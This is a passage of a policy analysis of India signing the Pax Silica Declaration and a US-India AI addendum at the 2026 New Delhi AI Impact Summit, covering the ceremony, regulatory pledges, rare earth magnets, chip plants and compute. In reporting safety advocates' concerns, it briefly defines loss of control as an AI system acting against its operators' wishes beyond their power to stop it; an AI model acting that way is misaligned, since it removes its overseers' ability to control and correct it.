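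India signed when it did because of the summit. Helberg had planned since December to attend it, and Gor's "next month" was the month of the summit. The American officials were going to be in New Delhi anyway, which is a simpler explanation for the choice of venue than Bhandari's. He argues that an AI summit was the natural place to sign because the Declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. That may have made the setting attractive, but Qatar signed without an AI summit.

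Gor probably mattered too. He filled an ambassador's post that had been vacant for nearly a year, and he had direct access to Trump and needed early results. Helberg called him "the bridge for this very moment". But Helberg was already in regular contact with Delhi, so Gor cannot have arranged the invitation from scratch on his first day.

Washington most likely decided to expand the group around the turn of the year, chose the summit as a convenient deadline for India, and resolved enough of the trade dispute in time for Modi's government to accept.

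### The ceremony

The signing took place on the morning of 20 February, the fifth day of the summit. Kratsios introduced Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who congratulated both countries and said that data centres and undersea cables depend on stable supply chains. Helberg was late, so the host asked Sanjay Mehrotra, the head of the American memory-chip maker Micron, to speak before him. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Keynote Adresses at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

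Helberg built his speech around the word "no". He recalled a saying attributed to Alexander the Great, that the peoples of Asia were slaves because they had not learned to pronounce the word, and said India had taught Alexander otherwise. He said India and the United States had both won their freedom by refusing a distant king, and would now say no to "weaponized dependency" and blackmail.

His examples pointed to China, though he did not name it. He spoke of "a great Indian city" that lost its lights to "a keystroke from across the border", apparently the Mumbai power cut of 2020, which some researchers have linked to Chinese hackers. He also spoke of friends who lost access to minerals "because a leader dared to speak her mind", almost certainly a reference to Japan, whose prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had angered Beijing with remarks about Taiwan.

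Helberg also attacked "global governance" and said that sovereignty comes from people who build smelters, oil wells and aircraft, not from "a global bureaucracy". He then turned to the bilateral addendum, which he presented as embracing a "pro-innovation approach" to AI. His praise for India's habit of refusing was somewhat at odds with Trump's order two weeks earlier, which had put India's oil purchases under American observation.

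Gor spoke next and credited Helberg with Pax Silica. He described a coalition to secure the whole "silicon stack", from mines to chip factories to data centres, and said that India's entry "isn't just symbolic, it's strategic, it's essential". He said India would bring engineers, a growing capacity to process minerals, and strength. He presented the trade deal and Pax Silica as successive steps. He called the interim trade agreement "concluded", but the two sides had only a framework.

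Gor and Helberg described the group differently. Gor spoke of nations that want technology to serve "free people and free markets", and he contrasted Bengaluru and Silicon Valley with "surveillance states". Later that day Helberg told ANI that members had realised that shared supply chains are "more binding than shared ideology" (*India-US working together at every layer of supply chain*, 2026). Helberg's description fits the membership better, because Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies. It is also easier for India, which avoids alliances built on ideology.

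Vaishnaw, speaking for India, said that students at 315 Indian institutions could use the full set of professional chip-design software, and that he could not count 20 such institutions elsewhere. He called India "a trusted country" and attributed that trust to Modi's foreign policy and the stability of a 5,000-year-old civilisation.

Helberg, Gor and Krishnan then signed while Vaishnaw and Kratsios looked on. Krishnan, a civil servant, signed for India with his minister, Vaishnaw, beside him. A civil servant's signature suits a non-binding text, and it let India treat the Declaration more as industrial policy than as a diplomatic alignment.

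After the photographs, Helberg moderated a discussion with Gor, Krishnan, Mehrotra, Randhir Thakur of Tata Electronics and an executive from the venture capital firm General Catalyst. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Plugs Into Pax Silica as AI Supply Chains Realign* (2026) quotes several of them from that day. Krishnan called the move "resilient collaboration with trusted partners who share our values". Mehrotra spoke of a "win-win ecosystem", and Thakur called Pax Silica "a timely and strategic step" and said that leadership in chips depends on "materials, innovation, and compute". Mehrotra's and Thakur's companies were both building semiconductor plants in India and had good reason to welcome closer ties. In the quoted remarks, neither executive mentioned a new investment that depended on the Declaration.

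### What each government emphasised

The American speakers presented the signing as a choice of sides in a contest. Gor ended his speech by saying that with India's entry "we choose to win". Vaishnaw presented it mainly as help for India's chip industry. According to Republic World, he said after the ceremony that Pax Silica would be important for chip design, manufacturing and supply chains, that ten plants were under way in India, and that young Indians would benefit. He described trust as something India had earned through its own foreign policy, while Gor tied it to membership of an American-led coalition.

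Both sides left out inconvenient points. Gor and Helberg did not mention how little the Declaration promises on access to AI technology. Vaishnaw and Krishnan, as quoted that day, avoided talk of blackmail and coercion, which would have annoyed Beijing.

The two governments disagreed most visibly about oil. Reporters asked Gor after the ceremony about India's Russian purchases, and The Wire quotes his reply: "There is a commitment." He said that the United States had seen India diversify and wanted nobody to buy Russian oil. Asked about this a few hours later, the spokesman for India's foreign ministry referred reporters to an earlier statement by the foreign secretary, who had said that India would "maintain multiple sources of supply" and diversify them as appropriate, which did not rule out Russian oil. India was also willing to consider Venezuelan oil, which the United States now controlled,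 but only if it was commercially viable.

Gor was also asked about the missing 18% rate and said it was "making its way through the pipeline". Hours later the US Supreme Court struck down the reciprocal tariffs, which Trump had imposed under emergency powers, and Trump announced a 10% tariff on imports from all countries instead. He had also used emergency powers to impose the oil penalty, so the ruling weakened his threat to restore it. The trade deal's original tariff terms, which had made it easier for India to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, had lasted barely two weeks. India soon began to reassess the deal, but its signature on the declaration stood.

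### The tenth signatory

Press lists from that week differ on how many countries had joined. Republic World and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East listed the same 11 members, including India and Greece. The Wire called India the tenth signatory, as the State Department did, but The Wire reached that number by including Greece and leaving out the United States.

Greece had not signed. The confusion probably arose because it had agreed a separate Economic Security Declaration with the United States at an energy meeting in Athens in November 2025. Its ambassador in Washington signed the Pax Silica Declaration only on 23 June 2026, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. India therefore became the tenth signatory on 20 February, after the seven governments that signed in December, then Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. This count is consistent with Helberg's reference on 3 February to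 "nine or so countries".

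## The bilateral statement on AI and the summit's own message

The Pax Silica Declaration is about supply chains. India signed a bilateral addendum of similar length alongside it, in which the two governments also took a position on how to regulate AI. In the full text printed by Kerala Kaumudi, the governments first say that the "physical backbone" of AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories, will probably define the century. They then state a view about risk and list three shared priorities: regulation that favours innovation, the physical AI stack, and free enterprise.

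### Promises and intentions

A joint statement of this kind is not legally binding, so its verbs are the best evidence of how far each government meant to commit itself.

| Priority | Verb | What the two governments attach to it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | "pledge to" | Adopt and mainstream rules that advance innovation and promote investment |
| Regulation | "aim to" | Champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" |
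| Physical AI stack | "plan to" | Deepen supply-chain cooperation under Pax Silica, including by "exploring" joint projects |
| Free enterprise | "seek to" | Let the private sector drive AI |
| Free enterprise | "endeavor to" | Ease flows of venture capital and research partnerships |
| Free enterprise | "intend to" | Work together on data centres, compute, processors, models and applications |

Only the first is a promise, and it is a loose one. The governments name no law, set no deadline, and give no test for telling a rule that advances innovation from one that holds it back. An Indian ministry could argue that compulsory labels on deepfakes advance innovation, because people avoid technology they distrust. It would have more trouble defending a rule requiring developers to get a licence before releasing any new model.

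The intended beneficiaries in the next sentence are builders, coders, creators, startups "and the platforms that enable them". Many of the largest platforms in India are American, so Google or Meta could quote that phrase to an Indian regulator as easily as a Bengaluru startup could.

The governments name energy, critical minerals, skilled workers and chips as subjects for joint work on the physical stack, but they name no project, site or sum of money for it. They go slightly further than the Declaration by mentioning mineral production, which could include mining.

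The free enterprise paragraph is the longest and has the softest verbs. It also contains what India probably wanted most, cooperation on "access to compute and processors for AI". The governments state only that they intend to work together on this, weaker wording than they used for GPUs in their trade statement two weeks earlier. The addendum therefore uses its firmest verb for domestic regulation, which Washington cared about, and one of its weakest for hardware.

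Helberg's X post about the new partnership fits this reading. It quoted the two sentences on regulation, according to Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*. The two governments had also declared an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The 35 economies that signed the June joint statement agreed to a milder approach that "promotes" both, according to the copy of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

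### The risk of failing to lead

Before listing their priorities, the two governments express a desire to move "beyond the paralysis of fear". They also state a shared belief that "a significant risk facing the free world" is the failure to lead in AI, rather than AI's advance. The wording "a significant risk" leaves room for other dangers, but they mention no other risk from AI in the text.

They gave no argument for this belief in the addendum. Kratsios (2026) gave one in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He compared AI with nuclear power, a source of abundance that he said the world had abandoned for decades. He argued that policy built around safety and "speculative risks" protects the companies already ahead and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He did not explain how, but the usual reasoning is that a company the size of Google can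 afford auditors and lawyers and a start-up cannot. He also warned that officials who centralise control of AI in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use it for tyranny.

This explains why a government might want fewer rules, but not why it matters who leads. Kratsios addressed that indirectly when he said American suppliers offer models "without embedded political orthodoxies" and infrastructure with less risk of backdoors (hidden ways into a system). The implied alternative is Chinese AI. If Chinese companies supplied the world, a health ministry in Africa or Asia might run its services on systems that Beijing could censor or enter. On this view, a democracy that slows its own developers gains no safety, because its rival's systems spread anyway.

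Those who want safety rules answer that some of the worst dangers do not depend on who is ahead. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Brakel said that people at the summit had discussed child safety, national security risks and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, which would be as dangerous in California as in Shenzhen. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that he hoped the summit would begin a process leading to binding international agreements on safety. Such agreements would have to be international because India, for instance, cannot regulate a laboratory in California or Shenzhen.

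Yoshua Bengio, another leading computer scientist, raised a different concern, that a country can lose out even if its own side leads. He told Nolan that a country can rely on a partner that seems trustworthy but should otherwise be preparing a "Plan B". He did not want two dominant powers each controlling part of the world. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, made a similar point in his summit speech, saying that every government and hospital running AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". The addendum does not make clear who is supposed to lead. If American companies lead and India buys from them, the free world has led, but India still cannot control whether the AI it uses is turned on or off.

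Kratsios had replied to some of this. He did not oppose all regulation. He named lack of trust and unclear rules as the two main limits on American adoption of AI, and said the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He preferred rules for particular sectors and uses, written as updates to existing law. His approach partly addresses Brakel's concern about children. It does much less about loss of control, because a banking regulator, for example, deals with a model only once a bank uses it, after the developer has built and released it.

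He responded to the worry about dependence by saying that American companies would build infrastructure that partner countries own: "They build it; it's yours." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that he took account of the widespread wish for sovereign AI and did not push every country to adopt the full American stack. A country that owns a data centre has more control than one that rents time on someone else's, but American export rules would still apply when it replaced the chips.

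Supporters of the addendum could also argue that binding agreements favour cheats, because democracies that obeyed a treaty while China secretly broke it would lose their lead and get nothing in return. This is a serious objection to a treaty that nobody can verify, but a weak one to national safety rules, which a government can enforce against its own developers. It also doesn't show that such rules would make democracies lose their lead. The comparison with nuclear power can also support either side. Fear did hold that industry back, but much of that fear followed accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl that better safety practice might have prevented.

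The governments' sentence is most persuasive as a warning that a country can lose a great deal by leaving AI to others. It is a much weaker reason to worry less about the technology, since a government can sensibly fear both the technology and the losses from neglecting it.

### India's rules before and after the pledge

India was already close to the American position when it signed. MeitY had released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, with seven principles and recommendations in six areas. On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, that India did not need a single AI law at that stage and could rely on existing laws and industry regulators. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) summarises both documents.

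The government called the guidelines risk-based. It acknowledged that AI could cause bias, discrimination, exclusion and unfair results, and said that the Information Technology Act and data-protection laws could deal with many of the risks. Two months later, Kratsios described nearly the same approach, with "smart updates" to existing frameworks and rules by sector. The pledge on regulation cannot have been a great concession for Krishnan, whose ministry had written the guidelines, because it continued a policy India had chosen for itself.

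Since then the policy has moved towards more regulation. In the summer, less than five months after signing the addendum, Krishnan said that existing laws had coped with the first challenges from AI but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks changed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). The concerns included cyber threats and deepfakes.

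On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He wanted it to focus on safety, which he called "the most important point" (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). He spoke at length about deepfakes luring people into believing and doing wrong things. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution", a mix of technical tools and law. Industry, he said, would be mainly responsible for dealing with the risks. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the planned paper as the foundation of India's regulatory framework for AI.

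Two weeks later, on 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now justified a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes called this a change in the government's stated position and noted that he did not say what had prompted it. He gave no draft obligations for banking, insurance or any of the other industries he named.

On 6 December, about a month after the consultation paper was due, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models. The article also linked the delay to worldwide concern over AI and encryption. Officials may want stronger provisions, or they may need time to catch up with the models. Helberg was in India that weekend, but MeitY gave a technical reason for the delay.

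There is no evidence so far that India has changed or dropped a rule because of the pledge. The addendum does not name the Information Technology Act or the data-protection laws, and the two governments did not ask for changes to either. But such influence can be hard to detect, since the public may never hear that an official left a clause out of a draft because an American company objected. The pledge is likely to matter most once MeitY publishes its paper and invites comments, when companies that dislike a proposal will be able to cite India's promise to the ministry.

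An Indian AI law would not necessarily break that promise. The governments also said they wanted "secure and trusted AI ecosystems", and a law against deepfakes or a duty to report cyberattacks could serve that aim. A single law covering every sector would be further from what Kratsios recommended, but he made that recommendation in a speech, and India did not formally agree to it.

### What else came out of the summit

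The summit's own text, the AI Impact Summit Declaration, also called the New Delhi Declaration, came out late on Saturday 21 February, the day after the Pax Silica ceremony. The first count of endorsers, in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), was 86 countries and two international organisations. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, which makes 89. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, presumably because others joined later. The embassy's list includes India, the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

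The endorsers organised their text around seven "chakras", or pillars: human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under most pillars, they "take note" of a voluntary project. A Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to widen access to basic AI resources. A Global AI Impact Commons would help countries copy applications that have worked elsewhere, and a network of scientific institutions would pool research capacity.

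These verbs are even weaker than the addendum's, since a government that takes note of a charter has not said it will follow it. Safety gets one short section, in which the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. A Trusted AI Commons would collect tools, benchmarks and good practice for anyone to use.

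The United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. MeriTalk observes that the New Delhi declaration's wording on security and innovation matches the Trump administration's position. This wording and a reference to respecting national sovereignty probably made it easier for Washington to endorse the declaration. It did so even though the declaration has no concrete commitments and Kratsios had told the summit that countries should not join "purely symbolic" international efforts.

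On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate pair of voluntary promises by AI companies. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the participants, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. MeitY, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, said the purpose is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also agreed to improve how they test their models in under-represented languages and cultural settings.

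The language commitment has practical value for India, where a farmer who asks a question in Marathi or Odia may get a worse answer than an English speaker would. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment the first of its kind and credit years of research and advocacy for it, but note that it is non-binding. The commitment on usage data depends heavily on what each company chooses to publish, and companies have little reason to release figures showing that their products replace workers.

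Neither commitment deals with the dangers Brakel listed, but at the 2024 Seoul summit, leading developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their most advanced models. Vaishnaw presented the New Delhi commitments as a different kind of governance, "a Global South-led perspective" that balances innovation with equity, according to PTI's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Russell was content that there were any commitments.

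### How far the two messages conflict

India endorsed both messages within about two days. Vaishnaw opened the summit on 19 February by calling for collective solutions to AI's risks and placing human safety at the centre, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). On 20 February Krishnan signed a statement about escaping the paralysis of fear, and on 21 February India appeared among the endorsers of a declaration inspired by the principle that "the world is one family".

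The summit declaration and the addendum conflict little on regulation, since both favour innovation and neither requires a safety rule. They differ more on who should benefit from AI. In the addendum, two democracies, India and the United States, want to lead the free world and remain "the architects of the future". In the summit declaration, 87 countries want AI resources to be affordable for all countries, including several that Washington would never call trusted partners. If an Indian institute used the new science network to share computing time with one in Iran, it could soon run into American restrictions on the chips. As long as both texts are voluntary, India can avoid such cases by choosing its projects.

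The sharper disagreement is over international rules. "We totally reject global governance of AI", Kratsios told the summit, and he said forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) repeated the message. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that China still argued for deeper cooperation on global governance, though less prominently than in Paris.

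India did not endorse the American rejection of global governance. Helberg attacked global governance in his speech at the signing, but the addendum contains nothing against it. The two governments speak in the addendum of pursuing "a global approach to AI", though one friendly to business.

Kratsios also framed his case to suit his hosts, using India's term for its foreign policy when he said that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable". He offered practical help instead of common rules. A National Champions Initiative would include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, and a new World Bank fund would help governments pay for adoption. Volunteers in a Tech Prosperity Corps, run by the Peace Corps, would help them put the systems to use.

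The United States wants some shared rules, provided that its own institutions and companies write them. In one of the programmes Kratsios announced, the US standards agency, NIST, helps industry develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Indian companies that build on American agents will probably adopt those standards without any treaty.

Vaishnaw suggested another way to make rules in his October speech, when he urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems, among which he presumably counts India, to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. This group would be much smaller than the UN forum Kratsios objected to, but it would almost certainly include China, so the United States would have to agree with China on how to evaluate American models.

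## What India brings to the supply chain and what it lacks

At the signing ceremony, Gor said India would bring engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals. Many of India's engineers already work for American chip companies, but the processing capacity is still mostly planned. India imports most of its rare earth magnets, as well as the processors its developers use to train AI models.

### Large reserves, few magnets

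India's beach sands and some inland deposits hold 13.15 million tonnes of the mineral monazite, which contains an estimated 7.23 million tonnes of rare earth oxides, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Rare Earth Strategy* (2026). The US Geological Survey estimates 6.9 million tonnes. Indian publications rank the country third or fifth in the world. The government also cites 482.6 million tonnes of rare earth "ore resources", but that figure includes the surrounding rock and gives little idea of how much metal India could extract.

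India produced only 2,900 tonnes of rare earths in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *China's Rare Earth Curbs Threaten India's EV Goals, Trigger Push for Alternatives*. At that rate, its reserves would last more than 2,000 years. A single state company, IREL, extracts the monazite. IREL belongs to the Department of Atomic Energy because monazite also contains thorium, a radioactive metal and possible nuclear fuel. The company has an extraction plant in Odisha and a refinery in Kerala, but its output mainly serves the atomic energy and defence sectors, according to Autocar Professional's *How Indian Industry and Govt were Caught Unprepared*, so carmakers have to look elsewhere.

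India buys finished rare earth magnets, mostly from China. It imported $291 million worth of them in the year to March 2025 but only $31.9 million of rare earth minerals and compounds, according to State Bank of India figures in Angel One's *India's Rare Earth Magnet Imports Soar to $291 Million in FY25*. The Indian government puts China's share of magnet imports between 2022 and 2025 at 60–80% by value and 85–90% by quantity.

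The tonnage is less certain. Energetica India's *The Rare-Earth Magnet Puzzle* gives 2,850 tonnes for 2024, while Outlook Business gives almost 54,000 for the following financial year. The larger figure probably includes ordinary magnets too, because at that tonnage India would have paid about $5 a kilogram, which is implausibly cheap for rare earth magnets.

Beijing's export controls of April 2025 were a response to American tariffs, but they hit India hard. In May, China's magnet exports to India fell to their lowest level in five years, according to Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026). Electric-vehicle makers faced production delays, and Bajaj, TVS and Maruti warned that they might have to halt production. There was still demand, as Outlook Business' *India Must Break China's Rare Earth Chokehold to Escape Industrial Checkmate* points out, and the factories had workers, but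 they were running short of magnets, a small component of each vehicle.

China later resumed exports on condition that Indian companies sign end-user certificates guaranteeing they would not send the materials on to the United States. The companies complied, and because they had no other large supplier, Beijing could use them to help enforce its controls on exports to the United States. India joined Pax Silica a few months later, and such a guarantee would now be awkward for a government that has agreed to build supply chains with Washington.

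India's main response is a 72.8 billion rupee scheme (about $755 million) that the government approved in November 2025. It is meant to create capacity for 6,000 tonnes of magnets a year, divided among up to five companies. Most of the money, 64.5 billion rupees, is a subsidy on sales over five years, or about $22 per kilogram of magnet if the plants ran at full capacity throughout. A sales subsidy suits the problem better than a construction grant alone, because plants outside China cost more to run as well as to build. The February 2026 budget added "rare earth corridors" for mining, processing and magnet-making in Odisha, Kerala, Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu.

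Mines minister G. Kishan Reddy has promised that rare-earth magnet production will start by the end of 2026, according to Outlook Business' *India to Begin Rare-Earth Magnet Production by Year-End, Says G Kishan Reddy*. Small-scale production has already begun. India has commissioned a 500-tonne plant for samarium-cobalt magnets and a pilot programme for the neodymium magnets that most electric motors use, but neither would have protected its carmakers in 2025.

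### Following one magnet back to the mine

The neodymium magnets in an electric car built in India today almost certainly came from China. Making them in India would require mining the ore, separating it into pure oxides, turning the oxides into metal and the metal into an alloy, then grinding the alloy to powder, pressing it and baking it into magnets. S&P Global's *India's ex-China rare-earth magnet capacity could emerge by 2029-31* (2026) includes a timetable for this from Rahul Kanuganti, vice-chairman of the Critical Minerals Association of India. The dates below are his, and the third column is a judgement about where other Pax Silica members could help.

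| Step | Position now | What membership could change | Likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | IREL mines a little monazite | Very little, since India controls its own mining | No firm date |
| Separated oxides | China dominates; IREL refines some | Long-term contracts for Australian oxide | Needed from 2028–29 |
| Metal and alloy | India lacks industrial-scale plants | Joint ventures and know-how, for example from Japan | 2028–29 |
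| Finished magnets | A small plant and a pilot programme in India | The same, and customers willing to pay more than the Chinese price | 2028–29, with significant scale by 2030–32 |
| Motor and car | India already builds them | Nothing | Now |

Membership could help India most by improving its access to rare-earth oxides. Indian magnet plants will at first need imported neodymium-praseodymium oxide, and heat-resistant magnets also need dysprosium and terbium, two of the seven elements that China restricted in 2025. Kanuganti considers Australia, a founding signatory, the most credible source outside China. Importing oxide would also spare new manufacturers from processing radioactive monazite, which is difficult and polluting.

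One emerging Indian magnet maker already has an arrangement for up to 500 tonnes of rare earth oxide a year from the Nolans project in Australia. Rare earths make up roughly 30% of a neodymium magnet's weight, so 500 tonnes is enough for about 1,400 tonnes of magnets before processing losses, less than a quarter of the planned output of the scheme's plants. Companies can sign such contracts without Pax Silica, and India also has a separate minerals agreement with Australia. The group could still help if it speeds up financing for a mine or refinery.

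Even if all the new plants run at full capacity, India will still need to import magnets. Kanuganti expects demand of about 8,220 tonnes in 2030, which would leave a gap of more than 2,000 tonnes. He does not expect a broadly resilient Indian industry until 2032–35. China also took time to build its lead. The IEA estimates that China made only about half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005.

India has little protection in the meantime. The government has set aside 5 billion rupees, about $53 million, for a stockpile of critical minerals through 2030–31, but has not disclosed which minerals it will buy first or how much. If China cut off supplies next year, other members could help most by sharing their own stocks, but the Declaration includes no arrangement for that.

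Rare earths are the most urgent problem, but copper is the largest by volume. Data centres and the power lines that supply them need a lot of copper. India is building new smelters, but the government projects that the country will still import about 95% of its copper concentrate in 2030. The smelters would add to refining capacity outside China but leave India dependent on foreign mines.

### Designers without a leading-edge factory

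Chip design is India's strongest contribution. The country has nearly a fifth of the world's design engineers, as Akbaruddin pointed out when India was left out of the first summit. The 315 institutions that Vaishnaw mentioned at the signing have trained around 68,000 students on professional design software, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*. In 2025 India opened its first centres for designing 3-nanometre chips, in Noida and Bengaluru, as Deccan Herald's *Major milestone for tech manufacturing ambition* reports. Raja Mohan cites Micron's claim that its Indian engineers have contributed nearly 2,000 patents since 2019.

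When an engineer in Bengaluru designs part of a chip for an American company, that company owns the design and decides where the chip is made. The Indian government is trying to help Indian companies develop and own chip designs. It has given 105 start-ups and smaller firms access to design software and approved financial support for 24 projects. Their chips are for products such as drones, surveillance cameras, smart meters, telecoms equipment and AI systems, and most have not finished prototyping.

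The Indian government subsidises chip plants through the India Semiconductor Mission, which by mid-2026 had approved 12 projects worth 1.64 trillion rupees, about $17 billion. Nine are packaging plants, which cut finished wafers into chips, seal the chips in protective cases and test them. These plants have no process generation of their own because other factories make the circuits.

Three of the 12 had started commercial production by July, all of them packaging plants. Micron's plant at Sanand in Gujarat is the closest to the AI business because it handles memory chips, which are scarce and which servers need in large numbers. Kaynes also has a plant running. The third, CG Semi's $870 million plant at Sanand, will package 200 million chips a year at first, according to *India's CG Semi starts chip production in Gujarat* (Stan, 2026). Tata's packaging and testing plant at Jagiroad in Assam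 was not yet on the government's list of plants in production.

The most ambitious project is Tata's factory at Dholera in Gujarat, India's first commercial plant for making silicon wafers into chips. Tata is spending 910 billion rupees (about $9.4 billion) on it, according to Puthiyetti (2026) in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. PSMC of Taiwan supplies the technology. Pereira (2025) reports in *India's first Aatmanirbhar Chip Fab* that the plant is designed to process up to 50,000 wafers a month.

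Vaishnaw said in September that the first wafer from the Dholera plant would probably come out in 2028 (Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026)). Tata says construction is at an advanced stage and on track.

Dholera will not make AI processors. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometres. The names no longer match any real measurement, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy for each calculation. Tata had promised to begin at 28 nanometres, but *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that it will start at 90, a technology more than two decades old. The government gives the starting range as 28 to 110 nanometres.

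This is far from what an AI chip requires. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon about three centimetres across. At the density of Intel's 90-nanometre Pentium 4 chips of 2004, the same number of transistors would cover an entire 300-millimetre wafer, the largest that chip factories use. Such a chip would also use far too much electricity to be useful. Moving from 90 to 28 nanometres would help a great deal but still leave India several generations behind the 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre lines on which TSMC makes AI chips.

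Older chipmaking processes are still useful for cars, household appliances and power supplies, and for the many simple chips that regulate electricity in an AI server. Tata plans to make such power-switching chips for Nexperia, a Dutch company, according to webindia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026). The Japanese supplier Fujifilm will invest about 7 billion rupees in a materials plant at Dholera, and Sumitomo Chemical, also Japanese, will supply chemicals and look into making them in Gujarat. Japan is a founder of Pax Silica, but neither deal depends on the Declaration.

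India will also face Chinese competition in this market. American controls on advanced chips pushed Chinese companies to invest in chipmaking at home, and China has rapidly gained market share in older chips, as Nandi of the Observer Research Foundation notes. When the Dholera plant opens, which could be in 2028, Chinese competitors could be selling similar chips at prices it cannot match. Pax Silica's language on dumping and overcapacity is more relevant to this problem than its language on advanced technology.

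The two plants that the cabinet approved in May also won't make AI processors. According to PMIndia's *India Semiconductor Mission*, Crystal Matrix in Dholera will make gallium nitride displays, and Suchi Semicon in Surat will package about a billion simple chips a year for power and industrial uses. Crystal Matrix will need gallium, a metal whose supply China dominates, so India's effort to build a chip industry could create new mineral dependencies.

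On 15 July 2026 the cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, the second phase of the India Semiconductor Mission, with 1.275 trillion rupees, or about $13.2 billion (w.media, *India approves US$ 13.23 billion for Semicon 2.0 scheme*, 2026). The first phase had 760 billion rupees (Goel, *Semicon India 1.0 vs 2.0*, 2026). The new money covers chip design, factories, packaging, research and training, as well as companies that make the machines, chemicals and gases used in chip factories. Projects can run for up to six years (India Semiconductor Mission, *Semicon 2.0*).

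The government wants research on more advanced processes but has not promised any particular one by a set date. Packaging is probably India's quickest way into AI hardware. Makers of AI processors mount memory beside the computing chip, which takes very precise assembly. Semicon 2.0 aims to attract some of the most advanced packaging technology. Even then, the wafers would come from Taiwan or another country with a leading-edge factory.

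### Compute and the electricity to run it

Indian developers need processors long before Dholera could make any. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme started in 2024, rents processor time to start-ups, researchers and public bodies at subsidised rates. It had about 38,000 processors at the end of 2025. Even if each matched an H100, they would make up about 0.25% of the 15 million H100 equivalents Epoch AI estimated worldwide. Bhandari credits India with widening access to compute but calls computing power the main bottleneck for its AI developers. He notes that the processing power comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own processors, so India still relies on foreign hardware, which the subsidy makes cheaper to use.

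Private projects are much larger. Google plans to spend $15 billion on a gigawatt-scale AI hub at Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh. A gigawatt is about a tenth of the power that all the world's AI chips required, according to the estimate cited earlier. At the same ratio of chips to power, a gigawatt could run well over a million H100 equivalents, dozens of times the IndiaAI total. Filling the site with current chips would cost far more than $15 billion, so the first investment probably covers only part of the computing equipment. Reliance, Adani and Tata are also working on large AI data centres, according to the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026).

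Supplying electricity to large data centres is more a local problem than a national one. A data centre that drew a full gigawatt all year would use almost 9 terawatt-hours, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 1,800 that India generates annually. But all of it would go to one site, which would need power lines, substations and a reserve supply for when solar output falls in the evening. Pax Silica lists energy among its areas of cooperation, and other members could lend money or sell equipment, but Indian utilities would have to build the connections.

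India can already export equipment for large data centres to other members, though this is a less glamorous part of the AI stack than processors. Bhandari points out that Indian companies are among the ten largest global suppliers of equipment such as backup power systems and switchgear.

Who owns the new data centres also matters. Google will decide how much of the capacity at Visakhapatnam to use for its own products and how much to rent to Indian customers. Because the processors will be in India, the government could tax them and regulate the site, but that would not guarantee access for an Indian university or ministry. The IndiaAI Mission has far fewer processors, but the government decides who may use them.

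### Access to American chips

Since India cannot make AI processors, it depends on American export rules, which have changed several times in two years.

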